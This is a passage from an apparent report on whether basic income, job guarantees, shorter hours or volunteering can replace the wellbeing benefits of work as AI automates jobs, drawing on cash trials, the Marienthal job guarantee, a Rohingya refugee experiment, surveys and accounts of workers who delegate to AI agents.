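Smaller American trials have had more encouraging results, so the country is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Stockton, California, 131 people received $500 a month for two years from February 2019. They reported less mental distress and more energy than a comparison group, according to *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*. *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026) found that Black women in Georgia who received the income in a randomised trial had less distress and better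 sleep after both one year and two. In the larger experiment in Texas and Illinois, by contrast, the benefits had faded by two years.

Recent pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area paid about $1,300 a month for one year. In Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), a reporter who had followed some of the recipients said he thought that small purchases, too minor to appear in economic data, had greatly improved their year. That may well be true, but the Texas and Illinois experiment would also have looked like a success if it had ended after twelve months.

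### Lottery winners

Lottery prizes can be far larger than any experimental payment. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish players between 5 and 22 years after a draw and compared winners of large prizes with similar players. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect lasted more than a decade without fading. They were especially satisfied with their finances. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

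The mental health questions covered anxiety and sleep, and also whether people felt important and able to solve everyday problems, according to *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a summary from SOFI, the Stockholm University institute where Lindqvist works. The last two items are close to purpose and a sense of agency. The index combines them with sleep and concentration, so it can't show how each one changed, but large sums of money evidently did little to raise the total score.

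Even the lasting gain in life satisfaction was modest. Bohmann and colleagues estimated it at 0.034 standard deviations for every $100,000, so a $1 million prize would add about a third of a standard deviation if the effect scaled proportionally. The German recipients gained about as much in general life satisfaction from a total of €43,200, making their gain per dollar roughly twenty times as large.

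Bohmann and colleagues argue that a monthly payment is easier to live on than a lump sum, which people have to manage and soon get used to. That could explain part of the difference. But the difference is twentyfold, so the German estimate may also be too high, which can easily happen with only 107 recipients. The lottery figures also describe people many years after they won, and nobody knows yet how the German recipients will feel after that long.

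### What people do with the time

Studying or caring for children fills much of the day, but people who do neither have to fill it themselves. The experiments provide evidence on whether cash leads people to take up caring or study, or just gives them more free time.

In the American experiment, recipients recorded their activities in a phone app on one weekday and one weekend day each month. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure and some on travel other than commuting. Vivalt and colleagues ruled out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, job hunting or self-improvement.

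The results for parents are hard to reconcile. OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, a summary by the organisation behind the study, reports that the payments led single parents to work 2.8 hours a week less, with no clear reduction among everyone else. Yet the phone diaries show a larger reduction in work among people without children at home, and parents spent no more time on childcare than before. Perhaps some single parents were already spending every hour they could on childcare and used the money to rest. The groups are also small enough that chance could explain the conflict.

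A few recipients took up study. Younger American recipients may have enrolled in more courses, but the increase was not statistically significant, and OpenResearch says it would not fully account for the fall in their employment. In Germany, the share of recipients in training or education rose by about three percentage points.

The German recipients spent 1.3 hours a week more with friends and appeared to sleep longer. They spent no more time watching entertainment or playing games than the comparison group. Volunteering rose by about 20 minutes a week, though this could be due to chance. Their lives didn't resemble the empty days of Marienthal, but the results give little support to the hope that people with a secure income will turn in large numbers to caring, study or community work.

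This matters because students and homemakers come close to employed people on Jahoda's latent functions. If cash leads few people into roles like these, the scores of today's students and homemakers don't reliably predict how most people would fare on a basic income. Someone who gained forty hours a week might look for a new role, but the experiments can't settle this because their participants gained only an hour and a half, too little to need one.

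### Pay without work during the pandemic

Furlough came closer to separating pay from work. Britain's government covered 80% of furloughed employees' wages, up to £2,500 a month, and employees on full furlough could not work for their employer. A cook whose restaurant had closed kept most of her pay and could still call herself a cook, but she no longer had shifts, colleagues or customers to feed.

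The main explanations of why unemployment hurts make different predictions about the cook. The norm account predicts that she would be fine, because nobody could blame her for staying at home. The agency restriction model predicts only modest harm, as long as she could live on 80% of her wage and trusted that this income would continue. Jahoda's model predicts more harm. If she kept her income and status but lost as much structure, contact, purpose and activity as an unemployed person, the weights from Paul and colleagues imply that her mental health would be about 0.2 standard deviations worse.

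An effect of that size would be hard to isolate in 2020. Lockdown also closed the cook's choir and kept her from seeing her friends, so she lost company that had nothing to do with her job. Comparing her with people who kept working under the same restrictions would partly solve this problem. But many of them worked from home in better-paid jobs, while others, such as nurses, faced a greater risk of infection. The cook also expected to return to work, or feared that the restaurant would never reopen. Either way, furlough interrupted her working life, and she had little reason to build a different kind of life.

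### Who would leave work for a guaranteed income

Surveys can cover larger and longer-lasting payments than any charity could afford. In the survey by Jacobs, a majority of workers said they would give up their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. The survey also tested other amounts, in steps of 10% of salary, and one worker in five said they would keep their job even if the guaranteed income were 120% of their salary.

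Jacobs sorted workers by whether they mainly valued the work itself, the company, the status or the pay, and the mix was similar across income levels and occupations. The share who would refuse 120% of their salary was also similar across incomes (21% of low earners, 18% of middle earners and 22% of high earners) and occupations (21% of white-collar workers and 17% of blue-collar workers). So some people without prestigious careers would miss their jobs too.

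The four groups differ less than one might expect. The typical worker who valued the work itself would leave for 80% of their salary, compared with 70% for the typical worker who valued the pay. After Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation, country and other characteristics, the average difference was about two percentage points. It rose to five or six points when he accounted for people who refused every offer, including nearly a quarter of those who valued the work itself.

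Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if AI takes many jobs but could fail to make up for what people lose. His figures support this for the fifth of workers who would refuse 120% of their salary to leave their jobs, although some of them might accept 150%. For most workers, the figures suggest that income could make up for the loss. Someone who loves her job but would leave it for 80% of her salary judges her free time to be worth more than the job's other benefits plus a fifth of her pay. She may be wrong, as Korinek and Juelfs warn, but the survey can't show whether she is.

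These answers are hypothetical, and saying you would resign is easier than resigning. Workers who valued their jobs for reasons other than money were also more likely to say they would volunteer or do something similar if they had a guaranteed income but could no longer do their present job. The American and German recipients did not clearly volunteer more, though most of them still had jobs. Google DeepMind, an AI developer where Jacobs has a post, supported the survey, and the polling organisation More in Common carried it out. The conclusion that cash may not be enough does not obviously serve an AI company's interests.

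### Why temporary payments say little about a permanent income

A three-year payment gives people a good reason to keep their jobs. A 30-year-old bookkeeper who resigned when the money started would have to find work again at 33, with a gap in her career to explain. In the American experiment, recipients took more steps to look for work in the final year of payments. With an income guaranteed for life, the bookkeeper might resign at once. She might also feel less need to save, and the German recipients' savings may be one reason their gains outlasted the payments.

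For decades, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, so the payment is neither temporary nor limited to a few people. Bernhard and colleagues cite research that found the dividend had no effect on employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, which is too little for anyone to give up work, so Alaska is no better a guide to what people would do with a full income.

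Experiments also leave the rest of society unchanged. Only 107 of Germany's more than 80 million people received the payments, so their friends still went to work and landlords had no reason to raise rents. Bernhard and colleagues accept that the effects of paying everyone are harder to predict. A universal payment would need much higher taxes or a share of the income from AI. It might also change how people regard those without jobs.

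Above all, the recipients had a choice, since none of them had lost a job because of the payment and those who stopped working had decided to. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Gabriel, 2026) reviews research on unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses in rich countries, China, India and the Gulf states. According to the review, how people fare without work depends on whether they chose to stop, whether they have other sources of the benefits that jobs provide, and how far social norms and the welfare system support them. People would have far less choice about stopping work in an economy where AI agents had taken most jobs than recipients had in the cash experiments.

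The same payment could therefore give people less agency if jobs were scarce. A German warehouse worker with €1,200 a month on top of his wage can refuse overtime, retrain as an electrician or save for a deposit on a flat. If his employer replaced him with machines and nobody else was hiring, the €1,200 would go on rent and food. He would have no overtime to refuse, and retraining might not lead to a paid job. To find out whether he would be better off with a job than with the money, researchers would have to offer some people work and others cash, as one team did in a refugee camp.

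## Whether public programmes can supply what jobs supply

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar. In 2017 the country's security forces attacked their villages, and more than 750,000 of them fled to camps in southern Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal jobs. The experiment gave some refugees part-time work and others the same amount of money for doing almost nothing, so comparing these groups shows what a job provides beyond its wage.

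### Work or cash in a refugee camp

The researchers recruited 745 people aged 18 to 45 in late 2019 and randomly assigned each block of the camps to one of three offers. For eight weeks, 415 people had a job that paid about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. Another 165 received 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute survey, and the remaining 165 received 50 taka for the same survey. The researchers estimate that 450 taka at least doubled what a refugee could consume in a week.

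Workers walked around their block four times a day, about three days a week, and recorded what fifteen of their neighbours were doing. The work took about two and a half hours each working day. They made marks under pictures of activities such as praying or napping, so they didn't need to be able to read. The researchers told the workers that aid organisations would use the figures to plan services, and a fieldworker checked the sheets every week for mistakes and copying.

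| Improvement compared with the 50-taka group (standard deviations) | Work | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Less depression | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Less stress | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Sense of control | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Feeling of stability | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Conversations with others | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Cash raised life satisfaction nearly as much as work did but had no clear effect on anything else in the table. Swedish lottery winners similarly gained more in life satisfaction than in mental health. Depression also fell more among the workers than among Rohingya mothers in another study, where it fell by 0.15 after a year of weekly counselling.

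When the eight weeks were over, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. Hussam and colleagues report that 66% would work the extra week for free. In the working-paper version of the study, more than half preferred an unpaid week to 200 taka for a short survey, although 200 taka was about as much as the average refugee had in savings. Workers were no more likely than cash recipients to expect work later, and giving some of them a certificate to show to employers made no difference to their well-being. This is some evidence that they were not offering to work for free in the hope of a permanent job, though some may have been.

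It is harder to say why the work helped. The researchers gave a random subset of the workers a calendar of their working days, and these people did no better than workers who learned their schedule week by week. Both groups had a schedule, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from having one. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than cash recipients, and people who had been especially idle beforehand did not gain more than others. The researchers also found little sign that the task's public purpose was responsible. The clearest difference was that workers thought they were worth more to their families.

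The same worker's well-being was about 0.1 standard deviations lower for each day since he last worked, so doing the work seems to have mattered, and a job title alone was probably not enough. Hussam and colleagues point out that participants could have organised a similar activity themselves at any time, but none had. This is close to Jahoda's claim that people need somebody else to set them tasks.

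The working paper also reports results for men and women separately. On an index that combines all seven measures, work raised men's scores by 0.23 and cash raised them by 0.05, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. For women the gains were 0.17 and 0.09, and chance could explain the gap. Men who received only cash rated their value to their families slightly lower than men in the 50-taka group did, though this result is also uncertain. A norm that men should provide for their families would explain the pattern. But the sample included only 223 women, all of whom had their husbands' permission to take part, and a direct test found no significant difference between the sexes.

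Hussam and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. Its participants had lost their homes, most had symptoms of depression, and they spent about eight hours a day on things like napping or sitting idle. Almost any occupation might have helped them. Someone with a comfortable income, a garden and a library card has more to do, so a job would probably help them less.

### The job guarantee in Marienthal

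From October 2020 to March 2024, the employment service of Lower Austria guaranteed a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. People qualified after nine months out of work. They first trained for about eight weeks, then took either a job with an ordinary employer, with wages subsidised by the service, or one in a new social enterprise. Workers at the social enterprise restored furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents and planned a cycle path. The organisers adapted the jobs to people's health and other duties, and paid at least the minimum wage for the occupation, around €1,500 a month. Everyone who received an offer accepted it, although they could have refused and kept their benefits.

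Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into pairs with similar ages, education, health and work histories. In each pair, they chose one person at random to start four months before the other. In February 2021, when the early group had jobs and the late group had just begun training, both answered a questionnaire on Jahoda's functions. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Function | Early group | Late group | Difference | How often chance alone would produce a gain this large |
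|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition (status) | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Social contact | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 12% |
| Collective purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 17% |

All six differences are in the expected direction, and chance alone would produce a combined gain this large only about once in a thousand tries. But the table compares 21 people with 22, and nearly a third of the combined gain comes from lower financial strain. Among the five latent functions, only recognition passes the usual 5% threshold, using a test that looked only for improvements. A test that also allowed for harm would roughly double the percentages in the last column, and recognition would no longer pass. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), an Economics for Inclusive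 Prosperity policy brief by Kasy and Lehner, describes large improvements in all five latent functions, which is more than these figures support.

The figures may also understate the effect of having a job. Starting early raised the share of days in work by only about 50 percentage points, so the full effect could be around twice as large. Time structure, the subject of the best-known observations from the 1930s, improved least, perhaps partly because the late group's training already gave them somewhere to go in the morning.

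Physical health, patience and willingness to take risks did not clearly change. Kasy and Lehner had expected no change so soon, and they take the result as a sign that participants weren't just telling interviewers what they wanted to hear. Anxiety and depression did not clearly improve either, which is more disappointing, since depression fell in the refugee camp. But the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

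Once the late group had jobs too, the randomised comparison was over, so Kasy and Lehner compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three similar towns. In February 2022, participants scored 0.13 higher on the combined measure of Jahoda's functions, about the same advantage as a year earlier. This is encouraging, but only 30% of the people in the other towns answered the survey, compared with 77% in Gramatneusiedl, and those who answered may not have been typical. *Helping long-term unemployed people back into work*, a summary from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, also reports that participants felt more in control of their lives.

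Before the late group started work, they already rated their social status 0.12 higher than unemployed people in the comparison towns did, although the two groups' overall scores on Jahoda's functions were practically the same. The promise of a job, or the training, seems to have been enough to raise their perceived status. The norm account would predict this, because someone with a job starting next month no longer looks like someone who has failed to find one.

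A guaranteed job might replace an ordinary one. If the social enterprise restores furniture cheaply, the local carpenter could lose customers and lay off an assistant. To check, Kasy and Lehner built a weighted average of similar towns whose unemployment had closely followed Gramatneusiedl's for ten years. Compared with this average, long-term unemployment in Gramatneusiedl almost disappeared and short-term unemployment did not clearly rise. Over three and a half years, participants were employed for 771 days, compared with 216 for similar people in the other towns. Most of the extra days were in subsidised jobs, but participants also spent more days in unsubsidised jobs, 198 compared with 169.

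The cost estimates have changed between versions of the study. In 2025, Kasy and Lehner reported that participants' extra income matched the extra spending, using data through 2022. In the version that a journal accepted in February 2026, they put the cost at €237 per participant per month and the income gain at €102. AMS (2026), the employment service's own report, instead gives €102 as the net cost. If the accepted version is right, the public paid €135 a month more per participant than participants gained in income. In return, participants' lives improved and the town got whatever their work was worth. The cost was this low largely because the same people would otherwise have received unemployment benefits.

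*Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2025) studied a much larger programme that gave long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over up to two years of fully subsidised work. The researchers compared people just above and just below the age limit. Two years after the programme ended, taking part had raised regular employment by 43 percentage points, mostly through moves to new firms and industries. As in Marienthal, they found no sign that other people lost jobs and no measurable short-run effect on health.

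That success depended on employers who were still hiring. If agents did most paid work, few participants could move on to ordinary jobs, and a guaranteed job would have to last for decades. It would then have to be a good job in its own right. No study has followed anyone in a guaranteed job for that long.

### Whether different people need different programmes

According to the policy brief, governments should offer both a basic income and guaranteed jobs. Long-term unemployed people like those in Marienthal may benefit more from a job. Most other people may benefit more from cash, as the German recipients did, because they already have structure and company and mainly lack security and freedom.

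This is plausible, but it comes from comparing two experiments that used different people and different questionnaires. Only the refugee camp experiment tested both offers on similar people. The division would also become less useful if agents took over most jobs, because people like the German recipients, almost all of whom had jobs, would then be in the position of the long-term unemployed in Marienthal.

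The brief makes a better argument about bargaining. Nobody has to accept a job that is worse than the public alternative, so a guaranteed job at €1,500 a month would force a hotel to offer its cleaners at least as good a deal, even if none of them left. A basic income would also help the cleaners bargain, because they could afford to quit. Both effects depend on the hotel still needing cleaners.

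Economists who assume that people choose what is best for them conclude that a work requirement can only make recipients worse off. Korinek and Juelfs's internality is a reason to doubt this, because someone may turn down a job they would later be glad to have. In Marienthal, people were free to refuse a job, but those who accepted one had to turn up. This may be a way around the disagreement, because people chose once and then had the outside pressure that Jahoda thought most people need.

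### Shorter hours, volunteering, service, courses and clubs

Governments could also spread the remaining work among more people by shortening the working week. Suppose that 1,000 adults in a town want to work and employers need only 10,000 hours of work a week. A 40-hour week would provide jobs for 250 of them, while a ten-hour week would provide jobs for all 1,000. Brookings, an American think tank, includes the length of the working week among the changes that policymakers could consider in response to AI.

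The refugee camp study offers some support for this, since about 7.5 hours of work a week was enough to reduce depression. Well-being fell with each day that passed after a person last worked, so several short days may be better than one long one. But the refugees had gained a job, while an engineer whose week shrinks from 40 hours to ten may feel that she has lost most of hers. She would also need another source of income, and a limit on hours can only share out work that employers still want people to do.

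Other programmes would each supply some of Jahoda's functions. Volunteering, for example, is a source of collective purpose. *A Latent Deprivation Perspective* (2020) analysed data on 5,887 older Americans and found that volunteers had fewer symptoms of depression. A stronger sense of purpose accounted for part of the difference, and higher perceived status for a smaller part. Depressed people are probably less likely to volunteer, so the study can't show how much volunteering itself helps.

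People may not keep volunteering, like the man who stopped going to the food bank on wet Tuesdays. The refugees may be a useful model. Of those who wanted the extra week of work, 99% completed it, though many had been willing to do it for nothing. They had set days, a box for their sheets and a fieldworker who checked them. A food bank that gave volunteers fixed shifts and rang those who didn't appear might keep more of them than one that invited people to drop in, although completion rates over one week are weak evidence about years of unpaid work.

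Civic service, a year or two of public work that every young adult does, may do more for status. This argument relies on the norm account. The policy brief notes that a benefit for everyone carries no stigma because receiving it reveals nothing about the recipient, and the same should be true of service that everyone performs. Service would also give a 25-year-old who had never had a job some training and a group of colleagues. But her service would end, perhaps with fifty years of adult life still to fill. If it were compulsory, it would also take away some of her agency while it lasted.

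Education can provide activity, and students already come close to employed people on Jahoda's functions. Courses for unemployed people have a worse record. In Marienthal, people in the first weeks of training scored no higher on the functions as a whole than unemployed people elsewhere, and UKRI reports that job seekers often have a low opinion of job-centre courses and are reluctant to attend. People may get far more out of a course on something they have always wanted to learn than one an official has sent them to.

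Opening more clubs to provide social contact might not bring people in. Marienthal's clubs lost members in the 1930s even after cutting their fees to almost nothing. Paul and colleagues also found, in pooled surveys, that social contact had little connection with mental health once they accounted for the other functions. Clubs would probably help most when members relied on one another, as singers in a choir do.

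There is no good evidence that any of these programmes gives people time structure. Even the guaranteed jobs in Marienthal improved it only slightly, if at all. But retired people did not clearly lack time structure, so many people may be able to build their own routine once they have had time to adjust.

### What people say they would choose

*What Do Unemployed Workers Want* (Lehner, 2026) analysed a 2021 telephone survey of 1,215 unemployed people in Austria. Respondents heard descriptions of a job guarantee and a basic income and said whether they supported each. The monthly payment described to them varied at random between €1,000, about the average unemployment benefit, and €2,000. About a third of Austrian workers earned less than €2,000.

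| Monthly payment | Support guaranteed jobs | Support guaranteed income | Would take the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 73% | 53% | 34% |
| €1,500 | 88% | 63% | 69% |
| €2,000 | 91% | 71% | 84% |

Guaranteed jobs were more popular than a basic income at every level of pay, but the comparison was not quite even. In the survey, the basic income would replace existing social benefits, while the jobs would be added to them. At the two higher levels, most people supported both policies, as did nearly half at the lowest, and hardly anyone supported only the basic income.

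The last column is more revealing because, at €1,000, the typical respondent would have gained little or no money by working. Even so, 34% would have taken the job, which suggests they valued something other than the pay, but 59% would have refused. The refugees were much more willing to work for nothing, perhaps because they had tried the job first and had so little else to do. The Austrians were answering a hypothetical question about a job they had never seen.

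People who had held more prestigious jobs were less willing to take a guaranteed one. That could be a problem if AI agents replaced many lawyers and accountants, because the people with the most status to lose might refuse the programme meant to restore it. People who had been unemployed for longer were also less willing. They may have lost interest in working, or the people who were least interested may have stayed unemployed longest.

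Americans seem to have similar preferences. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 people to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Respondents preferred a job guarantee to a basic income, although middle-aged people were more evenly split and consistent Democratic voters leaned towards a basic income. Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, found that 74% of US voters would support taxing AI companies to pay for job creation, and 59% would support taxing them to pay for a basic income.

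Cash is more popular when it looks like a share of the profits. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (June 2026) reported that, from a list of policies, people most often chose taxing AI companies and paying everyone a dividend. About 40% chose it, barely more than the 37% who chose free retraining.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* gave 1,041 people in 64 countries a similar choice between two imagined societies. In one, everyone had a guaranteed job with shorter hours and better conditions. In the other, everyone had a guaranteed income and work was no longer central. People preferred the first by 52% to 39%. The participants were internet users on a paid survey platform, and two thirds were under 35, so the figures don't represent any country's population.

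In their written explanations, supporters of guaranteed jobs cited purpose and social connection, but some also predicted that a guaranteed income would lead other people to drink, take drugs or commit crimes. Recipients in the German experiment did not turn to passive entertainment, though nearly all of them had jobs. Supporters of a guaranteed income wrote that it would let people do meaningful things without having to work to survive. Only 27% of respondents thought their current job met their own definition of a good one, so many who chose guaranteed jobs were probably picturing something better than the work they had.

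### Work that a machine could do better

Suppose a man in Gramatneusiedl spends a week restoring a chair, and everyone in town knows a machine could have done it better in an hour. His job gives him a workshop to go to and people to eat lunch with. But to have what Jahoda called collective purpose, he must be useful to others, and he may suspect the town is humouring him. If his neighbours think so too, he will gain little status from the job. This is a more serious objection to a job guarantee than its cost, which a richer society could easily afford.

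Most workers already know that somebody else could do their job better. This doesn't trouble an average plumber, because better plumbers are busy elsewhere. His work is useful because the pipe would keep leaking if he didn't fix it. Repairing the chair could be useful in the same way if computing power were scarce and nobody wanted to use it on old furniture, as Restrepo's model allows. But if anyone could get a better repair at almost no cost, the man would be more like a plumber who insists on fixing a pipe while a better one stands by, ready to do it.

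The two experiments provide only indirect evidence. The guaranteed jobs in Marienthal existed mainly for the people who did them, and those people still felt more recognised. The refugees benefited from a simple counting task, with little sign that its usefulness to the community was the reason. Both results suggest that people can gain from a job that the economy doesn't need. However, the elderly residents of Gramatneusiedl did get help, and the refugees had heard that aid organisations wanted their figures. Researchers could test the objection directly by giving two groups the same paid task and telling one of them that an AI system could do it better.

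Some work avoids the objection because its value lies in people taking part. The participants in Marienthal proposed some of the enterprise's projects, drawing on what they knew about the town. An AI agent could probably design a better cycle path than they did, but if it also chose the route, residents would no longer be making that decision about their own town. A community play needs local people on the stage, and replacing them with better actors would defeat its purpose. Similarly, a lonely man may be happy for a robot to bring his shopping but still want a neighbour to stay for coffee.

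Programme managers could therefore choose jobs by asking whether the people who benefit from the work would accept a machine's result instead. If they would, the worker is competing with the machine and will probably lose; otherwise, he is contributing something the machine can't replace. The test also rules out jobs in which a less capable human would endanger other people, as with the lifeboat crew.

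Paying people to take part in a public programme can make others doubt that they care. A lonely man who learns that his visitor gets €15 an hour may wonder whether she would come without it. Nurses and teachers face the same doubt, and most evidently convince people that they care. But it is easier to believe that of someone who chose the work than of someone an office sent. Letting participants propose their own projects, as the Marienthal programme did, should help, and it would also give them some say over their work.

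There may not be enough of this work for everybody. According to Lehner, India's rural job guarantee has employed between 5 and 100 million people a year since 2006, so governments can run such programmes on a very large scale. But the programme in Gramatneusiedl had to find suitable work for only 112 people over more than three years, and a country in which agents did most jobs might have to find it for most adults. A town needs only a limited number of cycle paths and community plays. Ten hours of work a week for each person would be much easier to find than forty, and a programme that required forty would probably invent tasks that neither the workers nor the town wanted.

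## What delegating to AI does to the people who delegate

The man restoring a chair in Gramatneusiedl might doubt his usefulness because a machine could do the job better. People in ordinary jobs can have the same doubt, even if their employers don't plan to replace them. Many also hand tasks to AI agents and check the results, so they can report what it is like to delegate while still having a salary and colleagues.

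### How an unused machine could make a job worse

In *Replaceable but Employed*, the University of Toronto economist Gans (2026) distinguishes the value workers place on producing something useful from the value they place on their own performance making a difference, both apart from pay. A machine that can do the task reduces the value of making a difference, even if nobody uses it, but doesn't affect the value of producing something useful.

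Take an invented example of a translator whose pages are worth £10 each to readers. Without her, readers would have to make do with a poor version worth £2. Suppose that her non-money benefit from each page is

0.1 × V + 0.3 × (V − F)

V is the value of the page, and F is the value of what readers would have without her. The weights mean she cares three times as much about her own contribution as about useful output in general. Then a company releases an AI system that could produce a version of the page worth £9.

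| Per page | Before the AI system | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of her translation (V) | £10 | £10 |
| Value of what readers would have without her (F) | £2 | £9 |
| Difference she makes (V − F) | £8 | £1 |
| Benefit from useful output | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| Benefit from her own contribution | £2.40 | £0.30 |
| Total non-money benefit | £3.40 | £1.30 |

Her pages are as good as before, but she has lost more than 60% of what she got from them besides money.

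When a job's benefits other than pay shrink, the worker's current pay determines how the loss is split between her and her employer. Suppose she would leave for another job unless her pay and the other benefits were together worth £8 a page. If the other benefits fall from £3.40 a page to £1.30, the lowest pay she would stay for rises from £4.60 to £6.70. If an old contract already pays her £6, she bears £1.40 of the £2.10 loss, and her employer has to add 70p to keep her.

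If the translator's pay rises from £4.60 to £6.70 a page, she may lose her job. Say the AI system costs £4.50 a page to run, which leaves the employer £4.50 from a £9 page. At her old pay, the employer kept £5.40 a page by employing her, so the AI system was the worse option. At her new pay, the employer keeps only £3.30, so the developer can charge up to £1.20 a page for access. If it charges the full £1.20, the employer is £2.10 a page worse off than before the invention, and the translator gets her £8 elsewhere. The invention is profitable for the developer, who gains £1.20 a page, but the employer and developer together lose 90p a page.

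Gans concludes that a developer's income can include some of the value of the meaning that its invention destroys. This gives developers an extra reason to automate tasks that people find meaningful, even badly paid ones. Workers or employers at firms that never adopt the machine still bear a loss, which is an externality because the developer has no reason to take it into account. In an earlier abstract, Gans put more weight on publicity, arguing that a convincing public demonstration could devalue human work without making the machine any better.

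All of this is theoretical, and nobody has measured the weights in the example. If the translator cared much less about her own contribution, the loss would be small. She might also compare her work with what would actually happen without her, and F would stay low if computing power were too scarce to spend on her pages. Some of the lost meaning may have rested on a mistaken belief that she was irreplaceable. Many people would rather know the truth than keep such meaning, although Gans counts it as a real benefit even if a truthful demonstration would dispel it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026).

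At least one person describes a loss very like the translator's. In the blog post *Grief of a Craftsman*, the software engineer suzyahyah (2026) recalls spending days on textbooks and mathematics before writing about a topic. Several drafts are now unfinished because an AI could generate better ones, which makes writing by hand seem "kind of meaningless". But AI also does much of the blogger's reading and summarising, which has taken away the fun, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of a machine that nobody uses.

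The same formula can also produce a gain. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and so has more time to understand her client and exercise judgement. Suppose this raises the value of her service from £10 to £30, while the AI alone would provide £15. With the translator's weights, the lawyer's non-money benefit would be £7.50, more than twice the translator's original £3.40. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI improves what a person can achieve by more than it improves what would happen without that person.

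### What robots did to factory and other work

Industrial robots have a longer record than AI agents. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) combined surveys of workers in 14 industries and 20 European countries with figures on robots per 10,000 workers. It used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of robots from other differences between industries and their workers. Doubling the number of robots lowered the meaningfulness workers reported by 0.9% and their autonomy by 1%.

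These effects are small, but robot use rose by 389% on average between 2005 and 2020. If the effect grows in proportion, that rise implies a drop of about 3.5% in workers' sense of meaning. Raising robot use in the food and drink industry to the car industry's level would reduce workers' sense of meaning there by 6.8% and their autonomy by 7.5%.

Only workers with repetitive tasks lost autonomy, and people who worked with computers, and so controlled a machine, did not lose any. But the loss of meaning was much the same whatever people's tasks and skills. A technician who programs a robot may have as much say over her day as before and still find the job less worthwhile. Gans's theory would predict this, but less variety or fewer colleagues to talk to could also explain it. The robots were also in use, so the study can't show that a machine does harm merely by existing.

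Nikolova and colleagues also review research on fear of replacement. In Norway, where about 40% of workers feared that machines would take over their jobs, robots increased this fear, and the fear reduced job satisfaction. Research in the United States and Europe instead attributed low satisfaction in easily automated jobs to monotony and lack of meaning. If that is right, some of these jobs were already unsatisfying before they were at risk of automation.

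### Whether AI takes the enjoyable tasks

People who expect AI to improve work usually assume that it will do the boring parts. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, tested this by asking 202 American workers to rate tasks from their own occupations, 171 in all, on 33 questions about meaning. They then had a language model, GPT-4o, imitate workers and rate 10,131 tasks. They called a task "exposed" if patents suggested that AI could do it or greatly speed it up.

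Exposed tasks, such as an art director's first layout, scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom to decide how to do the work. Less exposed tasks, such as counselling a student, scored higher for emotional awareness, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection. The less exposed tasks look much like the relational work that Imas expects to survive.

The result for creativity is doubtful. When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the human ratings, they confirmed the other six differences but not that one. The differences may also be slight, since the study counted any difference above 0.1 points on a five-point scale. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the workers' by about 1.1 points on average, though the workers disagreed with one another almost as much.

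A task's exposure to AI doesn't mean the worker will lose it. An art director might use AI to try twenty layouts and enjoy choosing among them, or her manager might generate the layouts and ask her to correct the spacing. Patents can't show which will happen. The study is evidence against the assumption that AI will leave people with the parts of their jobs they like best, and it provides no evidence that firms automate in the order Korinek and Juelfs's ideal planner would choose.

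### Engineers who now direct agents

Few people have delegated as much of their work as software engineers. In *The nature of my job has completely changed*, Smith (2026) writes that agents let her produce working, tested code "orders of magnitude faster" than before, but she dislikes what her job has become. She has loved writing code nearly all her life, but now she writes requirements, answers the agent's questions, reads its code and tests the result. She never becomes absorbed in the work, and four hours of it feel like six.

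Smith still decides what the software should do and whether it is good enough, so she keeps much of her agency over the product. She has lost the enjoyment of the work and much of the chance to use her skill. Competition and her team's expectations have also taken away her choice of how to work, because colleagues with agents would produce far more than she could alone. Competition could similarly force an insurer to stop checking its AI's decisions.

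Brian Rinaldi, another developer, has had a more mixed experience. In *The Joy of Programming* (Rinaldi, 2026), he says that he loved coding for its creativity and problem-solving, and that agents have improved the creative side but made the problem-solving much worse. He had many ideas but lacked the time or skill to build them. In 1996 he made an online grade book for his future wife, and within months it had thousands of users. If agents let someone like him finish ten such projects instead of one, most of them wouldn't exist without him. In Gans's terms, F is close to zero, and his contribution is large even though an agent wrote the code.

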